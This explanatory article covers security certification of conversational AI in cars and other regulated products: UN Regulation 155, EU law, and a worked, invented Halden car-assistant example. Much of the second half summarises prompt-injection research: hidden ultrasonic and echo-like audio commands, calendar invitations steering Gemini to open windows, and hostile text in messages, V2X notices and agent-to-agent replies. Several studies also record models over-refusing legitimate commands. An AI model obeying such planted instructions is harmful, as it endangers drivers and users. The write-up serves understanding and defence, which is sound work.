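# Security certification of conversational AI components in vehicles and other regulated products

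## What is certified, by whom and under which law

In product law, certification means that a recognised party signs a statement that a product or organisation meets a written set of requirements. Cars, medical devices, lifts and many other goods need such a statement before they can legally be sold. For a long time the requirements dealt mostly with accidents, such as brakes failing or casings overheating. Since the early 2020s they have increasingly covered deliberate attacks too, because the products now contain computers with outside connections.

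Over the same years manufacturers began to build language models into these products. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which it does well enough to hold a conversation. Mercedes-Benz tried ChatGPT in the voice assistant of its American cars in 2023, and Volkswagen followed in Europe in 2024. A conversational component takes open-ended speech or text, passes it to a language model, and answers or acts. It also brings a weakness that the older product rules were not written to address. In prompt injection, the language model treats text or sound it receives as an instruction, though neither the manufacturer nor the user gave it.

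How much a buyer can conclude from a certificate about that weakness depends on who signed it and what exactly the signature covers.

### Who signs, and about what

Type approval is an authority's decision, made before sale, that a product design meets the rules, and it covers every unit built to that design. Cars are the standard example. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle cyber security rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), each participating state names a public body as its approval authority, which signs the approval. The authority may appoint an organisation, called a technical service, to do the testing and auditing. The approval applies to a "vehicle type". Two cars belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces, as far as these matter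 to cyber security. The approval form lists the factories, the technical service and the test report but has no field for an expiry date, so an approval has no fixed term, though the authority can withdraw it.

In a management-system certificate, an authority or auditor confirms that an organisation's processes meet a standard, without certifying any individual product. Regulation No. 155 also requires a certificate of this kind. Before an authority can approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer must hold a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes by which it finds, treats and monitors the risks of attack. The model certificate annexed to the regulation has space for the manufacturer's name and address but not for a vehicle. The certificate is valid for at most three years. If it lapses, this counts as a modification of every approval that depends on it, and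 the authority may eventually withdraw those approvals.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, audits the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people who run it, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The agency contrasts this with how it handles conventional vehicle regulations. It works the same way under the related UN Regulation No. 156, where it audits the software update management system (SUMS).

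Under self-declaration, the manufacturer itself signs for its product's compliance. In EU product law, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The procedures leading to the declaration, called modules, are lettered A to H, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how they differ. Only module A lets a manufacturer do without a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a member state has designated to check other companies' products. Legislators intend module A for simple, low-risk goods. The declaration has no expiry date. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify whole cars against the federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale.

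A self-declaration can also be part of a stricter procedure. Before an authority grants a CSMS certificate, a representative of the manufacturer signs a one-sentence form attesting that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained", and the authority must check this claim.

Where the law does not require approval, a company can choose to be certified. It hires a certification body, usually a private firm, to audit it against a published standard, and they agree on the scope. The certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. The usual standard in the car industry is ISO/SAE 21434, on cyber security engineering for road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that Regulation No. 155 corresponds closely to this standard, so a certificate against it can help an applicant but cannot replace the authority's own. Companies that build AI can be certified against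 ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, which also covers processes. An AI supplier's certificate therefore usually provides some information about its paperwork and staff, but very little about how its model responds to hostile input.

### What a conversational component consists of

The language model is only one of several components that work in sequence. In a voice product, the first are a microphone and a small detector that reacts to a wake word. Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, although some newer models process the sound directly.

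Next, ordinary software assembles the input for the language model. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the manufacturer writes and the user normally never sees. The user's sentence and the earlier turns of the conversation follow. The input may also include entries from memory, which are notes kept from past conversations, such as a home address, and retrieved content, which is text the software fetched in order to answer, such as a web page or an incoming message. The last part is a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model receives all of this as one long sequence. The manufacturer can mark where each part begins, but the marks are just more input, and no mechanism ensures that the model treats a web page only as information.

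The model returns either text, which a speech synthesiser reads out, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as setting the driver's window to half open. Conventional software, not the model, acts on the request. It either decides whether to run the function or runs it automatically, then returns the result to the model as further input. One spoken request can lead to several rounds of this.

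The chain usually runs in two places. The wake-word detector sits in the product, since few people would accept a microphone that streams to a server all day. Large language models need more memory and computing power than most products contain, so they tend to run in a cloud, often with a smaller model on board for simple commands and for places without a signal. Functions that move hardware have to be carried out in the product. An authority that inspects a car in its workshop therefore has only the onboard part of the assistant there, and the cloud part can change during the inspection.

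In this invented example, a car maker called Halden puts an assistant in its cars' infotainment system, the computer behind the central screen. Speech recognition and the synthetic voice run in the car. The transcribed text goes to a server that Halden operates, which adds the system prompt and memory and forwards everything to a large model in an outside provider's cloud. The provider sells the same model to thousands of other customers. The assistant can search the web, read out and send text messages on the driver's phone, and control the navigation, climate system (including the windscreen defroster), windows, cabin lights and headlamps. It has no tool for steering, brakes or door locks.

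Suppose the driver says, "Read me the message from Jonas and take me to the restaurant he suggests." The car turns this into text, and Halden's server passes it to the model. The model calls a tool to get the message, which the car fetches from the phone and sends to the cloud. The model then requests a web search for the restaurant's address, receives a page, and makes a last tool call to set the destination while the voice reads out Jonas's message. In under a minute, the model has taken in words from the driver, Halden, Jonas and whoever runs the restaurant's website. Jonas and the restaurant should not be able to give the car orders, but their words reached the model by the same route as the driver's.

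Halden's type approval names a vehicle type, and its CSMS certificate names Halden. Neither names the model provider, which could not obtain its own approval because, as the Vehicle Certification Agency explains, Regulation No. 155 is open to vehicle manufacturers only. Halden has to manage the provider as a supplier risk, through contracts and evidence. No one therefore certifies the assistant itself. The approval covers it as one part of a car's electronics, and anything an authority established about it has to be found in the documents behind the certificate.

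### Which law applies to which product

The same assistant software would fall under different rules in a car, an infusion pump and a kitchen speaker, because the law that applies depends on the product. For medical devices in the United States, the relevant provision is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, on "cyber devices". The Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives recommendations on that section and on the security documents that an application should contain. The other entries in the table are European, except Regulation No. 155, which is international.

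| Product group | Law on security before sale | What the law demands | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | UN Regulation No. 155, compulsory in the EU through Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | CSMS certificate for the manufacturer, then type approval for the vehicle type | Approval authority |
| Medical devices, EU | Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and 2017/746 | Declaration of conformity, plus a notified body's certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices | Manufacturer, notified body |
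| Medical devices, US | Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Marketing authorisation after a review that includes security documents | FDA |
| Connected consumer products such as speakers and toys, EU | Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027; until then the radio equipment rules | Declaration of conformity and CE marking, in some cases with a notified body | Manufacturer, sometimes notified body |

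Security regulation is furthest along for cars. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's list of EU dates, Regulation No. 155 has applied to new approvals of ordinary cars, vans, lorries and buses since 6 July 2022 and to existing approvals since 7 July 2024. It has applied to existing approvals of cars built in small series since 7 July 2026. An assistant in a car on sale today is therefore covered by binding security rules, while makers of smart speakers are still preparing for the main rules that will apply to them.

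### Where the Cyber Resilience Act stops

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the European Union's general law on the security of products "with digital elements", a category that includes almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or a network. Article 2 excludes products covered by the two medical device regulations, such as insulin pumps, and those covered by Regulation 2019/2144, such as cars. Regulation 2019/2144 is the type-approval law that makes Regulation No. 155 binding on car makers in the EU.

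The legislators explained the exclusions in the preamble. Medical device law, they wrote, already obliges manufacturers to manage risk and take IT security measures, and it has had its own cyber security guidance since December 2019. For vehicles, they pointed to the certified management system, the rules on software updates and Regulation No. 155 itself. They justified the neighbouring exclusion for aircraft slightly differently, stating that the existing certification delivers the level of assurance the act aims at. For cars, they stated only that requirements and specific assessment procedures exist. A recital carries limited weight, but it would be a mistake to read the vehicle exclusion as a finding that the vehicle rules are as strict as the act.

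Whether the act applies depends on the product, so it can cover only one of two devices that do the same job. The act does not cover Halden's built-in assistant, but it probably covers a voice assistant that a driver buys in an accessory shop and sticks to the dashboard, unless vehicle approval law covers that device.

Annex III of the act lists "important" products, which face a stricter assessment. The list includes general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home and connected toys that talk. Manufacturers may assess their own products only if they have fully applied the recognised European standards, specifications or certification schemes; otherwise a notified body must be involved. Under Article 7, building an important product into another one does not by itself subject the host to the same procedure, so a refrigerator with a built-in virtual assistant need not face the assessment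 that a smart speaker does.

The European Union's act also covers "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance without which the product could not perform one of its functions, but only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed on its behalf. It does not cover a cloud service that somebody else develops outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If a speaker company rents a general-purpose model from an outside provider, as Halden does, the act covers the company's own server but quite possibly not the model. The manufacturer must still exercise due diligence over third-party components, and a separate directive on network security applies to larger cloud companies, but neither requires an assessment of the model as part of the speaker.

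Under the text adopted in 2024, the product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, connected speakers and toys fall under an older delegated regulation that brought into effect three requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive, on preventing harm to networks, protecting personal data and preventing fraud.

### Vehicles under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems across all sectors and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Chapter III sets out these duties, which cover risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security. For products that already have their own safety law, how the act applies depends on which section of Annex I lists that law. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, and a high-risk system in one of those products must meet the act's requirements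 as well as the sector's. Section B contains the laws on road vehicles, aircraft, ships and railways. Machinery was added to Section B this summer.

Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the act. As amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act subjects a high-risk system in a vehicle to Article 6(1), which determines whether it is high-risk, a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, such as road tests, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial environments for new systems, can apply later. The requirements of Chapter III do not bind car makers directly but are meant to reach them through vehicle law. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, sector laws will take up corresponding requirements "in due course". The legislators ordered the Commission to write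 equivalent rules for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028, but they set no such deadline for cars.

This leaves a gap directly relevant to prompt injection. The act's requirements address risks specific to AI, and the European Union lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among them. The requirements will apply to a high-risk voice interface in an infusion pump, but not to one in a car until they are written into vehicle law. For now, the approval authority uses Regulation No. 155, whose list of threats refers to servers, messages, ports and malware.

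### Would an infotainment assistant be high-risk?

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, both of which must hold. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. A car needs an authority's approval, which appears to satisfy the second condition. The first depends on whether Halden's assistant is a safety component.

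Under the definition as amended in July 2026, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. Halden's assistant has no such purpose, so only the second test could apply. The new paragraph 1a of Article 6 excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and convenience, which nearly describes Halden's product. However, the new paragraph 1b still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended.

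The European Commission's draft, published two months before the amendment, gives examples of what is and is not a safety component. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy is not one. Lane assistance in a car is, even if its maker presents it as a way to improve the driving experience, because unexpected steering can cause a collision. Software that schedules heating around a family's habits is harmless if it fails, but software that optimises combustion in a gas boiler is a safety component if the boiler's design lets a fault produce carbon monoxide.

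For Halden, each tool has to be assessed separately. A badly chosen restaurant hurts nobody, and a wrong cabin temperature causes only discomfort, which the draft expressly disregards. A defroster that fails to start in January is harder to dismiss. The headlamps are the main problem. If a tool call can switch them off on an unlit road at night, the assistant can put the car into an unsafe state, which is one of the draft's descriptions of endangerment. If the lighting controller ignores such a command while the car is moving in the dark, the same malfunction endangers no one. The classification can therefore depend on conventional software that contains no AI. The Commission seems to accept this, since it names system architecture and failure modes as the key evidence.

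It is less clear whether an attack counts as a malfunction. The draft counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions and allows for causes outside the product, such as an unforeseen data format. A model that follows an instruction on a web page would seem to fit, but none of the draft's examples involves a deliberate attacker. The definition also covers danger to property, while paragraph 1b covers only health and safety, so an assistant that lets rain in through an open window may or may not qualify. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

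On the current text, an assistant confined to climate, messages, navigation and web search is probably not high-risk, and one with unrestricted control of the headlamps probably is. The distinction matters less in practice for a car, because Article 2(2) exempts the high-risk assistant from the Chapter III duties. That exemption covers only high-risk systems, so on a plain reading a car assistant that is not high-risk remains subject to the act's general transparency rules, such as the duty to mark synthetic audio. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, which has no bearing on security.

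The classification will matter much more for products in Section A once the high-risk duties apply. The July regulation moved the start of those duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for the separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Once the duties apply, the maker of a high-risk medical assistant and the company that supplies its model will need a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the maker must receive. Halden can ask its provider for the same terms but has no right to them under the AI Act.

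## How hostile instructions reach an assistant by voice and by network

In the restaurant example, Halden's model received the words of the driver, Jonas and a website as one sequence. An outsider who controls any part of that sequence has some chance of steering the assistant. The chance depends on how the model handles the sequence and how many routes lead into it.

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

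Engineers faced a similar problem years ago with databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. Suppose a garage's website asks customers for a surname and pastes whatever they type into an SQL query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead changes what the query does, and the database may return every customer's record. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, known as SQL injection. The website sends the database a query with a blank for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The query's meaning is already fixed when the surname arrives, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname to look up.

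A language model has no such blank. It works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and computes from all the tokens so far how likely each possible next token is. The system prompt, the driver's request and Jonas's message all become tokens that influence the result. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user's words more weight than a retrieved web page. This training helps, but it only changes probabilities, and an attacker who finds the right wording can shift them back.

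In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals against treating the two attacks as the same problem. Developers currently try to detect injection attempts, to train models to rank instructions above data, and to mark which parts of the input are data. According to David C, these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. The piece recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its special permissions. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. With a language model, David C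 argues, they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging, and a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't show how often attacks succeed, which could be once in ten attempts or once in a million. The difference from SQL still matters to anyone who has to approve a product. An inspector can read a website's code to confirm that every query is parameterised, but reading a language model's code can't settle the equivalent question, so the inspector has to measure how the model behaves or check what the surrounding software lets it do.

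### Jailbreaks, mistakes and ordinary hacking

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who controls the whole input and tries to make the model drop limits that its developer set. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who plants an instruction in content that the model reads for the user. The outsider controls only that content, does not know what the user will say, and has to avoid being noticed.

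Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), in *DriveSafe*, wrote one unsafe user request for each of 129 kinds of driving risk and put the requests to six language models, all now superseded. Claude 3 Haiku refused between 40% and 86% of the requests, depending on the area of risk, and Mistral Small refused no more than 19% in any area. A driver who gets illegal overtaking advice by asking for it has not suffered an injection. A malicious passenger, whom Kumar and colleagues also mention, is the borderline case. Halden treats a passenger as a user, but the driver may see the same person as an intruder. Whether a passenger's command counts as injection depends on whom the manufacturer allows to give orders, so the manufacturer has to decide that before anyone can test for injection.

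An assistant can also misunderstand a request when no attacker is involved. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) cites a car-assistant benchmark in which even the strongest reasoning models consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks that depended on resolving an ambiguous request. Misunderstanding can resemble an attack when an innocent message contains an instruction. A friend might write to the driver, "Open the windows when you get near the coast, the air is wonderful." If the assistant reads this out at motorway speed and lowers the windows, it has mistaken a third party's sentence for the driver's order, as it would in an attack, although nobody has attacked the car.

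A conventional software exploit uses a flaw in ordinary code. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reported one that affected models from Honda, Toyota and Jeep, among others. Such an attack needs no language model, and correcting the code can end it. Some incidents combine a software flaw with instructions planted in text that a model reads. Stappen and colleagues describe EchoLeak, in which a hostile email sat in a victim's inbox until an ordinary question led Microsoft 365 Copilot to retrieve it, and CurXecute, in which text in a public Slack channel reached the AI agent in the Cursor code editor. Both have entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. A vendor can patch the software that lets a planted instruction do damage, for example by adding a missing permission check, but the model could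 still treat text in an email as an instruction.

### The voice channel

Another person in the cabin can give the assistant hostile instructions without any equipment, because the microphone picks up the back seat as well as the driver. A written transcript does not show who spoke unless other software adds a label. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they have such a label. Each of its 202 scenarios gave the model a transcribed command, the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), the vehicle's state and the available tools. It also stated whether the car had authenticated the speaker and whether it had flagged the voice as a possible recording. The model had to choose among seven responses, including running the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving the driver to do it by hand. For example, if a passenger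 asks a parked car to unlock all its doors, the expected response is to ask for confirmation.

GPT-4o and two Gemini models chose the expected response in 83% to 89% of the scenarios. Each of them ran the command immediately in two or three of the 161 scenarios where it should not have. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, did so in 22. This matters for cars that switch to a smaller onboard model when they lose the signal. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B made only six such errors, but it also refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out.

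The figures probably overstate how well the models would perform in a real car. The models were told the speaker's role, whereas a car has to work it out from sound. The researchers also wrote the rules that determine the expected responses and included those rules in the models' instructions. Many of the scenarios involve no attacker, only a request that is unclear or made at the wrong moment, so the errors reflect poor judgement more than weak resistance to attack.

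A vehicle's assistant may pick up speech from a radio advertisement, a phone on the passenger seat or a car in the next lane. The wake word gives some protection, since the assistant should ignore speech until it detects the word. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after that, when the user is already talking and an attacker's audio plays over the user's voice. They paired harmless spoken requests with malicious ones, disguised the malicious speech in ten ways, and mixed the two into 2,160 digital recordings. They gave these to eleven models that process sound directly, in a test environment with simulated tools. Another language model helped judge whether the resulting tool calls served the user or the attacker.

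The attacker's request succeeded in 49% of cases on average. The disguise made a large difference, as these averages over the eleven models show.

| Disguise of the hostile speech | What a person nearby would notice | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to ultrasonic frequencies | Little or nothing | 82% |
| Broken into pulses | Short, odd noises | 76% |
| Foreign language | Speech that the listener may not understand | 72% |
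| Dialect | Speech that is hard to follow | 56% |
| Changed speed | Distorted speech | 42% |
| Whisper | Faint, unclear speech | 6% |

The ultrasonic figure should be read with caution because the method relies on distortion inside a physical microphone, which a digital mix does not pass through. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. However, Flash-Lite may look more secure partly because it often fails to follow any instructions. With no attack, it carried out only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

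Liu and colleagues then played the sound through the air. The mean success rate was 69% with the source half a metre from the device and pointing straight at it. The rate fell to 28% when they moved the source 90 degrees to the side, although some combinations of model and disguise still succeeded about half the time. They also tried the foreign-language attack on three models at distances from two to five metres. It worked in ten of twelve cases, but twelve cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

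These were bench tests, and conditions in a car could make the attacks easier or harder. Most seats are within two metres of the microphone, but door loudspeakers seldom point at it, and road noise covers quiet sounds. A car can also subtract what its own audio system is playing, because it has the original signal, but it cannot do this for a passenger's phone. A driver may also notice that something is wrong during a successful attack. When the hostile audio covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, the models often completed fewer than a fifth of the users' own requests.

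A replayed or cloned voice defeats a different safeguard, the check on who is speaking. A replay is a recording of the driver, and a clone is synthetic speech that imitates the driver from a sample. Older voice assistants accepted only a short list of phrases, so a thief needed a recording of the driver saying one of them. Many more recordings are useful against an assistant that accepts free speech, and cloning removes the need to have recorded the right words. Liu and colleagues built a detector that separates overlapping voices and blocks a second speaker's commands, but they say it becomes less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well. The detector also blocked 35% of harmless requests in background noise from a small meeting room with several people talking, so it may block many harmless requests in a family car.

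Attackers can hide spoken commands in sound that people do not notice. In 2017, DolphinAttack moved commands up to ultrasonic frequencies, which people cannot hear but which the electronics of many microphones shift back into the range of speech. In 2023, an attack called NUIT used sound close to the upper limit of hearing. Both targeted older assistants that matched speech to simple commands. Liu and colleagues later tested the ultrasonic method on the Doubao AI Smartphone, which has a built-in AI agent. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory spoke a harmless request while an ultrasonic loudspeaker, fed by a signal generator and an amplifier, sent a hidden one. About 60% of the inaudible attacks succeeded, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared its live location and sent the link to the attacker by text message. To attack a car this way, someone would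 have to place similar equipment near its microphone.

Chen and colleagues took another approach, called AudioHijack. They start with an ordinary clip of speech, music or background sound and let an optimisation program make small changes until the model produces the response the attacker wants. The changes resemble the natural echo of a room, so a listener hears a slightly reverberant recording. To make each clip work whatever the user says, they optimised it against 100 user instructions and then tested it on 100 new ones. Across 13 openly available models, the average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The kinds tested included refusing the user's request, searching the web, downloading a file, and reading the calendar and emailing its contents. In the calendar test, Voxtral Mini reached only 59%, because it often asked the user for confirmation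 before sending the email.

They also tested three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral through the companies' online interfaces. The clips triggered unauthorised tool calls in 58% of attempts on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral Mini and 41% on Voxtral Small. These rates are somewhat inflated, since the researchers used only clips that had already worked on a local model. The method also requires the internal parameters of the target model or a closely related one, which Halden's attacker would have only if the provider or somebody else had published such a model.

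Chen and colleagues gave the clips to every model as digital files and did not play them through a loudspeaker. In a car, engine noise and cabin echo might well destroy such fine changes. Halden's design is a further obstacle, because speech recognition in the car turns sound into text before the language model receives anything, while AudioHijack targets models that take in sound directly. But a voice message also arrives as a file. If Jonas's phone sends a recording and the driver asks for a summary, a model that processes sound directly receives the clip undamaged through the network.

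### The network channel

Cars' outside connections were a security problem before cars had language models. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reported research that traced more than a third of connected-car software vulnerabilities to external apps, websites and cloud services. In a car with a conversational component, the same connections also deliver text that the model may act on, even if the software carrying it has no flaw. In some vehicles, cameras can also deliver such text. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) described an experiment in which printed signs misdirected a driving model.

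Messages are the most direct route, because anyone who has the driver's number can send one. The text is harmless until the assistant reads it, usually when the driver asks what has arrived. Stappen and colleagues treat the message's arrival and its activation as separate paths. They also describe a variant in which a manipulated WhatsApp message persuades the driver to speak the harmful request aloud, so the request would pass a check on the speaker's voice. If the assistant has a memory, the damage can outlast the conversation. Their example is a stored rule that sends the car's position to an outsider whenever the temperature passes a certain value, and that would remain even if the original message were deleted.

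The clearest demonstration with physical effects used calendar entries. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations with hostile instructions in the title to their own accounts, which used Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant retrieved the titles. Google had divided the assistant into specialised agents that only a coordinating model could start, so the calendar agent could not call the agent that controls the home. However, it passed the planted text to the coordinator with its results. The planted instructions were to wait for a common reply such as "thanks". When the user next gave one, the coordinator called the home agent, which in separate trials opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in the researchers' apartment.

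The researchers' filmed demonstrations show that the attack was possible on a product in public use, but not how often it would work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a related attack from the same work, notes that a planted entry takes effect only if the assistant retrieves it, which is not guaranteed. Some users' calendar settings also keep out invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google then added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for injected instructions, so the results describe the assistant as it was in early 2025. The attack needed only one tool that reads outsiders' text and another that moves something. Halden's assistant has no calendar tool, but it reads messages and operates windows.

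An attacker can reach more people through a web page, but has less control over whom. The attacker writes the text once and waits for somebody's assistant to fetch the page, without knowing the driver's number or even that the driver exists. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's language model approve it. A restaurant's page can contain hidden text too. In a car, the attacker barely needs to hide it, because the driver hears a spoken answer and never sees the page.

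Vehicles and roadside equipment also exchange short radio messages, a technology known as V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"). The core messages consist of numbers such as position and speed, but free text often accompanies them in hazard warnings, roadside advisories, maintenance notices and navigation updates (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026, *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*). Senders sign their messages digitally, and receivers check the signatures. A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of a recognised credential and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the text is safe to give to a language model. Dewangan and Msahli consider an insider with valid credentials who signs a hostile sentence. Such an attack is possible only where a system passes the text to a model, for example to read out roadworks notices.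 The paper covers models at the roadside and in control centres, and its tests used simulated data, so it does not estimate how often such an attack would succeed in a car.

Other agents are the newest route for hostile instructions. Instead of searching the web for a restaurant, an assistant can contact the restaurant's own booking agent and negotiate a table. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines the format of such exchanges. Stappen and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich examined what the protocol guarantees. It uses HTTPS to encrypt the connection and OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access, to establish that the other side is authorised. None of this checks the content of messages, which can include unrestricted text, files of any kind and structured data with arbitrary entries. Even names, descriptions and status notes are free text. The protocol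 leaves validation to the receiving agent.

Suppose Halden adds such a connection and an attacker takes over the restaurant's booking agent. The agent's credentials remain valid, so Halden's server accepts its reply, which confirms a table for eight o'clock and contains, in a description field, a sentence addressed to the assistant. According to Stappen and colleagues, the protocol does not distinguish instructions that began with a person from those that began with another agent, and both enter the model's input with equal privilege. They add that the structured format may increase the risk, since developers who would check a user's typed text may trust a field with a defined type.

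Communication protocols, including those for email and the web, normally leave content to the receiver, but the receiver is now a language model that processes every word it is given. A conventional booking program would take the date and time from the reply and ignore the description. Halden is therefore responsible for filtering the reply, since neither the protocol nor the restaurant will do it. Stappen and colleagues based their conclusion on the specification and left tests on production systems to future work, so how often real assistants would follow such a sentence is unknown.

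Some attacks need no tool call. Stappen and colleagues describe a scenario in which another agent sends a false warning of imminent engine failure and the assistant reads it aloud in the car's own voice, perhaps while the driver is in the fast lane. They cite research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after they had used a voice system. They also expect a busy driver to approve requests that the same person would question at a desk. If they are right, asking the driver for confirmation, as Google's assistant now does before sensitive actions, will protect people less well in a moving car than at home.

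## Vehicle type approval applied to an assistant

UN Regulation No. 155 has no rule written for prompt injection. Any legal duty for a car maker to protect its assistant against such attacks has to come from the regulation's general requirements for vehicle types, which apply on top of the CSMS certificate. How much those requirements achieve depends heavily on documents that the car maker prepares itself, so this section follows Halden through an application.

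### What Halden submits

Under UNECE's definition of a vehicle type, Halden could sell the assistant only in its more expensive cars and still need just one approval, provided all the cars have the same designation, essential electronics and outside connections. The language model runs in the provider's data centre, so replacing it changes neither the car's electronics nor its interfaces. Going by the wording of the definition, this creates no new type, although Halden may have to notify the authority under the rules on modifications. A new link to other companies' booking agents looks more like a change to the external interfaces, but the authority would have to judge whether the change was essential.

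Halden's application includes a formal documentation package. The package describes the systems relevant to cyber security and how they interact with each other and with the outside world, the outcome of Halden's risk assessment, the mitigations, the tests and their results, and how Halden took account of its supply chain. Halden may keep further material in-house if the authority can inspect it at the time of approval. Halden must keep all of this available for at least ten years after production ends, by which time the provider will probably have withdrawn the model that the package describes.

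Some of the information the authority needs belongs to the model provider. Suppliers can ask for confidentiality, but they or the manufacturer must still give the authority enough information to assess the vehicle's security. Otherwise, the authority must refuse approval. It is unclear what would be enough for a language model, though the authority would learn more from records of the model's behaviour under attack than from its source code.

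UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) has adopted a document on how authorities should interpret each requirement of UNECE Regulation No. 155. Italy's approval authority drew on it in July 2022 for its own methods and criteria under the regulation. According to the document, manufacturers can hardly impose binding requirements beyond their suppliers' suppliers, and contract clauses can serve as evidence that they manage supplier risks. Halden rents its model directly, so it can write such clauses. A car maker that buys a finished assistant from an electronics firm, which in turn rents the model, is already at that limit because the model provider is its supplier's supplier.

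### The risk assessment

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires Halden to identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover the individual elements and their interactions with each other and with external systems. Halden must consider the risks from every threat in Part A of Annex 5, the regulation's threat list, and "any other relevant risk".

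Under the interpretation document, critical elements may be parts that contribute to vehicle safety, environmental protection or theft protection, or parts that provide connectivity or matter for sharing information, such as gateways between the car's internal networks. An assistant that reads web pages and switches headlamps seems to meet more than one of these criteria. But the manufacturer selects the critical elements, and the authority sees its justification afterwards.

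Car makers have had a reason to treat assistants as outside type approval. *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, a set of slides by Abate, a Volvo Cars employee working with the international car makers' association OICA, lists steering, brakes and driver assistance as relevant to type approval, and infotainment, speech recognition and heated seats as not relevant. The slides date from before 2024, and this was a fair summary of the technical rules, since a car maker does not need approval for how well its speech recognition works. However, Abate also counted the certified cyber security management system as relevant, and Regulation No. 155 applies to the whole vehicle. An engineer who carried the label "not relevant" over into the risk assessment would leave out the assistant, even though it processes text written by strangers.

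### Prompt injection in the threat table

Annex 5 numbers each threat, gives at least one example of an attack, and assigns mitigations with codes such as M10. It lists SQL attacks as a way to break into a server. No entry mentions language models, so Halden has to look for the closest entries. The entries and mitigations in this table are UNECE's, but the attacks on Halden's assistant and the judgement of how well each entry fits them are interpretation.

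| Annex 5 entry | Attack on Halden's assistant | Listed mitigation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Spoofing of messages by impersonation | A stranger sends a text that appears to come from Jonas | M10: verify authenticity and integrity of messages | Good for a forged sender, none for a real one |
| 6.1 Accepting information from an untrusted source | The model reads a restaurant page with a hidden instruction | M10 | The threat fits well, but the check only confirms which site sent the page |
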